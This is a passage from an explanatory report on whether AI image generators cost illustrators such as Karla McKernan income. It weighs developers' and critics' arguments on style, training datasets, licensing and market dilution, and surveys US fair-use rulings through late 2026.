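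To separate them, researchers could compare artists whose names were popular in prompts with similar artists whose names weren't, using income records from before and after 2022. The comparison could mislead, because users probably picked names that were already well known, and a well-known artist's income might have changed differently anyway. Researchers would need artists to share their income records, and the companies that run the generators to share prompt records.

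## How do AI developers and commentators answer?

Some defenders of AI image generators say artists won't lose out in the long run, because a generator is one more tool and new tools create new work. Others, including the companies McKernan sued, mostly argue that copyright protects an artist's particular pictures, but not a style or a share of the market. On this view, an artist could lose income without anyone having broken the law.

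McKernan told Noveck and O'Brien about writing to some AI companies to ask them not to use McKernan's work, and hearing "absolutely nothing" back. When the reporters asked for comment in August 2023, Stability AI declined, and Midjourney and DeviantArt did not reply.

### Is a generator just another tool?

People who expect artists to do well often compare generators with older machines. Williams's *AI and Artists' IP* quotes a website by technology enthusiasts that likens people who fight such advances to "whittlers mad at power tools". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026), a digital rights nonprofit and a tech-industry coalition, made the argument more carefully in a brief supporting the AI developers in a copyright case over novels. The two groups wrote that portrait painters once feared the camera would replace them, but photography led to a revival of portrait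 painting. Painters also began to earn money from photographic reproductions of their work.

The groups argue that generators let more people make pictures, citing artists who used them to create fat, Black characters for science fiction and fantasy. They consider these users authors, and note that the US Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works made partly with AI.

Generators let more people make pictures, including many who would never have hired an illustrator, but users can gain while illustrators lose. The camera is an imperfect comparison, because nobody had to copy paintings to build one, and a photographer couldn't get a picture in a living painter's style by typing the painter's name. Even if portrait painting revived as a trade, the painters who lost customers to the camera may not have been the ones who got the new work.

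When Creative Bloq's interviewer raised the "just another tool" argument, McKernan answered, "AI is not a tool, it's a plagiarism slot machine." They said users can't know how the program weights their words, whether they or the algorithm contributed more to a picture, or whether they could make the same picture again. The last point is wrong for Stable Diffusion, which produces practically the same picture if the user keeps the same model, prompt, settings and starting noise. The plagiarism charge is separate, because better controls wouldn't change whose paintings the developers used.

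McKernan objects to companies collecting pictures without consent and then making money from them. "I do not have any issues with AI," McKernan said in the same interview, adding that it could make people's work easier.

### Are the pictures new, and can anyone own a style?

Stability AI said in a court filing that its software creates "entirely new and unique images" that rarely or never resemble the training images. In its April 2023 motion to dismiss the case, the company also said that the artists had not identified any infringing output. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress cite MIT research, published in August 2026, in which researchers often could not trace generated images to any particular training data. The two groups say that the more pictures developers train a model on, the less any one picture affects a given output.

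That is probably right for most generated images, although researchers have extracted some near-copies from Stable Diffusion. It is less convincing for name prompts, which steer the generator towards one artist's work. In an example Williams describes from the artists' 2023 complaint, the prompt "chef" gave ordinary-looking cooks in Midjourney, while "gerald brom chef" gave hulking demons in a kitchen, much like the fantasy paintings of Gerald Brom, one of the plaintiffs.

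Copyright law generally allows this kind of imitation. Guadamuz, the Sussex legal scholar, told Woods and Ma that copyright does not cover the patterns and styles that models learn. That rule is a good one, because if artists could own styles, the heirs of the first art nouveau illustrators could have charged everyone who later worked in the style. Guadamuz added that even if a generator were a collage tool, as the artists' lawyers claimed, collage is an accepted art form and counts as fair use. The reporters noted that courts often decide collages case by case.

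The artists' best reply is that developers copied whole pictures before they had a model. Guadamuz's point is a strong defence of the images a generator produces, but the lawsuit's central claim is about the copies made to train it. Some of the other artists also brought claims against Midjourney under trademark law, which can protect a distinctive look.

Stability AI was still making the argument about style in October 2026, in a lawsuit by EVOX Productions, which says LAION's datasets included about 104,000 of its car photographs. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability AI says EVOX is trying to own a "look" made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. It also says that users, not the company, make the outputs, and that EVOX sued too late, because Stable Diffusion and the datasets had been public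 for more than three years. If the court accepts the argument about timing, illustrators who have not yet sued could also be too late. The hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

### The defence of the LAION dataset

Christoph Schuhmann, the Hamburg schoolteacher who runs LAION, told Noveck and O'Brien that he had no regrets. His project is a nonprofit and only publishes links to images that are already public. He said he understood why artists were worried, and predicted that within a few years nobody would be able to tell generated content from professional work. That prediction is consistent with economic harm, since clients who can't see a difference have less reason to pay an illustrator.

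The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress defend free datasets like LAION's because these collections let researchers and startups build models without gathering billions of images themselves. The groups argue that if developers had to clear the rights to every item, only a few very rich companies could afford to compete.

McKernan replied in the Creative Bloq interview that people created the dataset for nonprofit use and companies then exploited it for profit. This is a stronger criticism of Stability AI than of Schuhmann, because publishing a list of links is different from downloading the pictures to build a commercial product. Schuhmann's defence doesn't cover the companies that downloaded them.

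### Could developers ask and pay?

McKernan says developers should have asked artists for consent. "The default should have been opt-in," McKernan told Creative Bloq, arguing that artists can't opt out of a dataset they don't know they are in. McKernan hopes artists will be able to license their work to AI companies for pay and credit.

Developers' supporters answer that there are too many copyright owners to ask for permission. The law professor Matthew Sag, whom the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress quote, says that licensing "does not scale", because few owners control enough material to be worth negotiating with. The groups add that if developers needed licences, they would have to leave out "orphan works", whose owners nobody can find.

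Paying per training image probably wouldn't help McKernan much. To replace the $10,000 a year that McKernan says they lost, a developer would have to pay more than $300 a year for each of the thirty or so pictures the artists found in the training data. At that price, all the images in LAION-5B would cost nearly $2 trillion a year. Charging each time someone used McKernan's name in a prompt might work better. A fee of about 83 cents on each of 12,000 prompts would bring in $10,000, but only once, and users with a cheap subscription might stop using the name.

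Some licensing has proved possible. In July 2023 Ben Brooks, then Stability AI's head of public policy, told a US Senate hearing that "there is no arrangement in place" to pay artists. By late 2025 the company had announced partnerships with Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group to develop AI music tools, according to a 2026 court brief by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. But a record company can license a large catalogue in one contract, while illustrators mostly own their pictures individually. Illustrators would probably need a collecting society, an organisation that licenses many people's work together and shares out the money.

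### What have developers changed?

Midjourney used to advise its users to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style". It removed that tip from its website two weeks after McKernan and the others sued, according to Williams. People kept using artists' names, as the demon chefs in the complaint ten months later show.

Other companies offered artists ways to opt out. DeviantArt began labelling its members' work as off limits to AI training by default in November 2022, after members protested against its DreamUp generator. Stability AI said the following month that artists could remove their pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. Both changes came after developers had trained the first Stable Diffusion models, so neither removed McKernan's pictures from those.

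OpenAI, which McKernan did not sue, went further in restricting the use of artists' names in prompts. In September 2023 it announced that its DALL-E 3 generator would decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. This probably stops casual imitation, but a user can still describe an artist's colours, brushwork and favourite subjects without naming them.

It is unclear how well McKernan's name works in prompts for the newest generators. Williams got recognisable styles from DreamUp by naming Andy Warhol and Roy Lichtenstein, but both are dead and far more famous than McKernan. A newer model might respond weakly to McKernan's name because its developer used different pictures or captions, or because the company blocks the name. But Stability AI released the early versions of Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and cannot change the copies people already have, so if McKernan's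 name worked in one of those copies in 2022, it still works today.

### Why lost income matters in court

Stability AI told Woods and Ma that anyone who thinks its training isn't fair use "does not understand the technology and misunderstands the law". US judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it.

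McKernan's kind of loss is most relevant to the fourth factor. The clearest example of market harm is a copy that buyers choose instead of the original, such as a pirated print. The broader market dilution argument is that generated works can harm the market by crowding out human ones, even if none copies a particular work. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) traces this argument to Kadrey v. Meta.

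In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about this within days of each other. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. The authors who sued had complained that the model would lead to a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining about schools that teach children to write well, and said that copyright law isn't meant to prevent that kind of competition.

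In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with teaching pupils, because one person with a language model can produce far more than any pupil. He thought that market dilution would often be enough to defeat a fair use defence, and that it would hurt little-known authors more than famous ones, which may be true of illustrators too. But he ruled for Meta, because the writers who sued had offered almost no evidence that the market for their own books had been diluted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the facts before the judge, so neither settles the question for image generators.

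Even Chhabria's approach would fit McKernan's story imperfectly. The fourth factor concerns the market for existing works, whereas the commissions McKernan lost would have produced new ones. Lost print sales, or lost fees from authors who wanted an existing painting for a cover, would fit better. Lost commissions might still help show that overall demand for McKernan's work has fallen.

### The 2026 briefs on market dilution

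The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress say that dilution is ordinary competition. Suppose a developer trains a model on one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels and millions of other works, and readers then buy romances written with the model instead of her books. The groups argue that Quinn has no right to stop those romances or to be paid, even if her sales fall, unless the romances are substantially similar to what copyright protects in her novels. They add that a rule against dilution would spread beyond AI to writers like Naomi Novik, who learned to write through fan fiction and later published novels that competed with the fantasy works she had learned from.

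The best response is Chhabria's point about scale. Novik could write perhaps a book or two a year, and copyright law has never dealt with a reader who could produce thousands. But if scale is the problem, judges would have to decide how much competition is too much without a threshold in the Copyright Act.

The Copyright Alliance supports the copyright owners in a case against OpenAI. It argues that training does not transform the works, and that even transformative training would not automatically be fair use. It also argues that companies already buy licences for AI training, so developers who take the material for free cause market harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress call the licensing argument circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law entitled them to one. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the lost-fee argument for similar reasons. Dilution avoids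 the circularity because it concerns lost sales, so it is the more promising argument for illustrators.

The Copyright Alliance also relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about portraits of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The court held that licensing one of the portraits to a magazine served much the same purpose as licensing the photograph. A generated book cover likewise serves the same purpose as an illustrator's cover. But Warhol worked from one identifiable photograph, and a picture generated in McKernan's style may not come from any particular painting.

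### Rulings since 2025

The first US appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training went against the developer. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit found that Ross Intelligence had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a legal search engine on its summaries of court decisions. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance thinks this should worry companies that make generative AI (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use.

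The Third Circuit's decision in the Ross case may not help illustrators much. Jahner (2026) pointed out before the decision, in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that Ross's product did not generate anything and competed directly with Thomson Reuters' own. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. But paintings are more creative than legal summaries, and creative works usually get stronger protection under the second fair use factor. The decision does not bind Judge Orrick, whose California court is in a different circuit.

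The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the case against OpenAI. Outside groups filed 56 briefs, of which 29 support the authors and publishers, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight support neither, by Kang's count. At least 44 discuss market dilution. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Midjourney and Runway, both defendants in the artists' lawsuit, filed in support of OpenAI. The US Department of Justice has also urged Stein to find that training is fair use.

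Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* that in October Stein struck out evidence of lost sales in that case, a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of hiding a funding conflict of interest. The author denies it, but the plaintiffs did not fight to keep the study.

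Stein had not ruled on fair use by mid-November 2026, but he will probably do so well before Orrick does in the artists' case.
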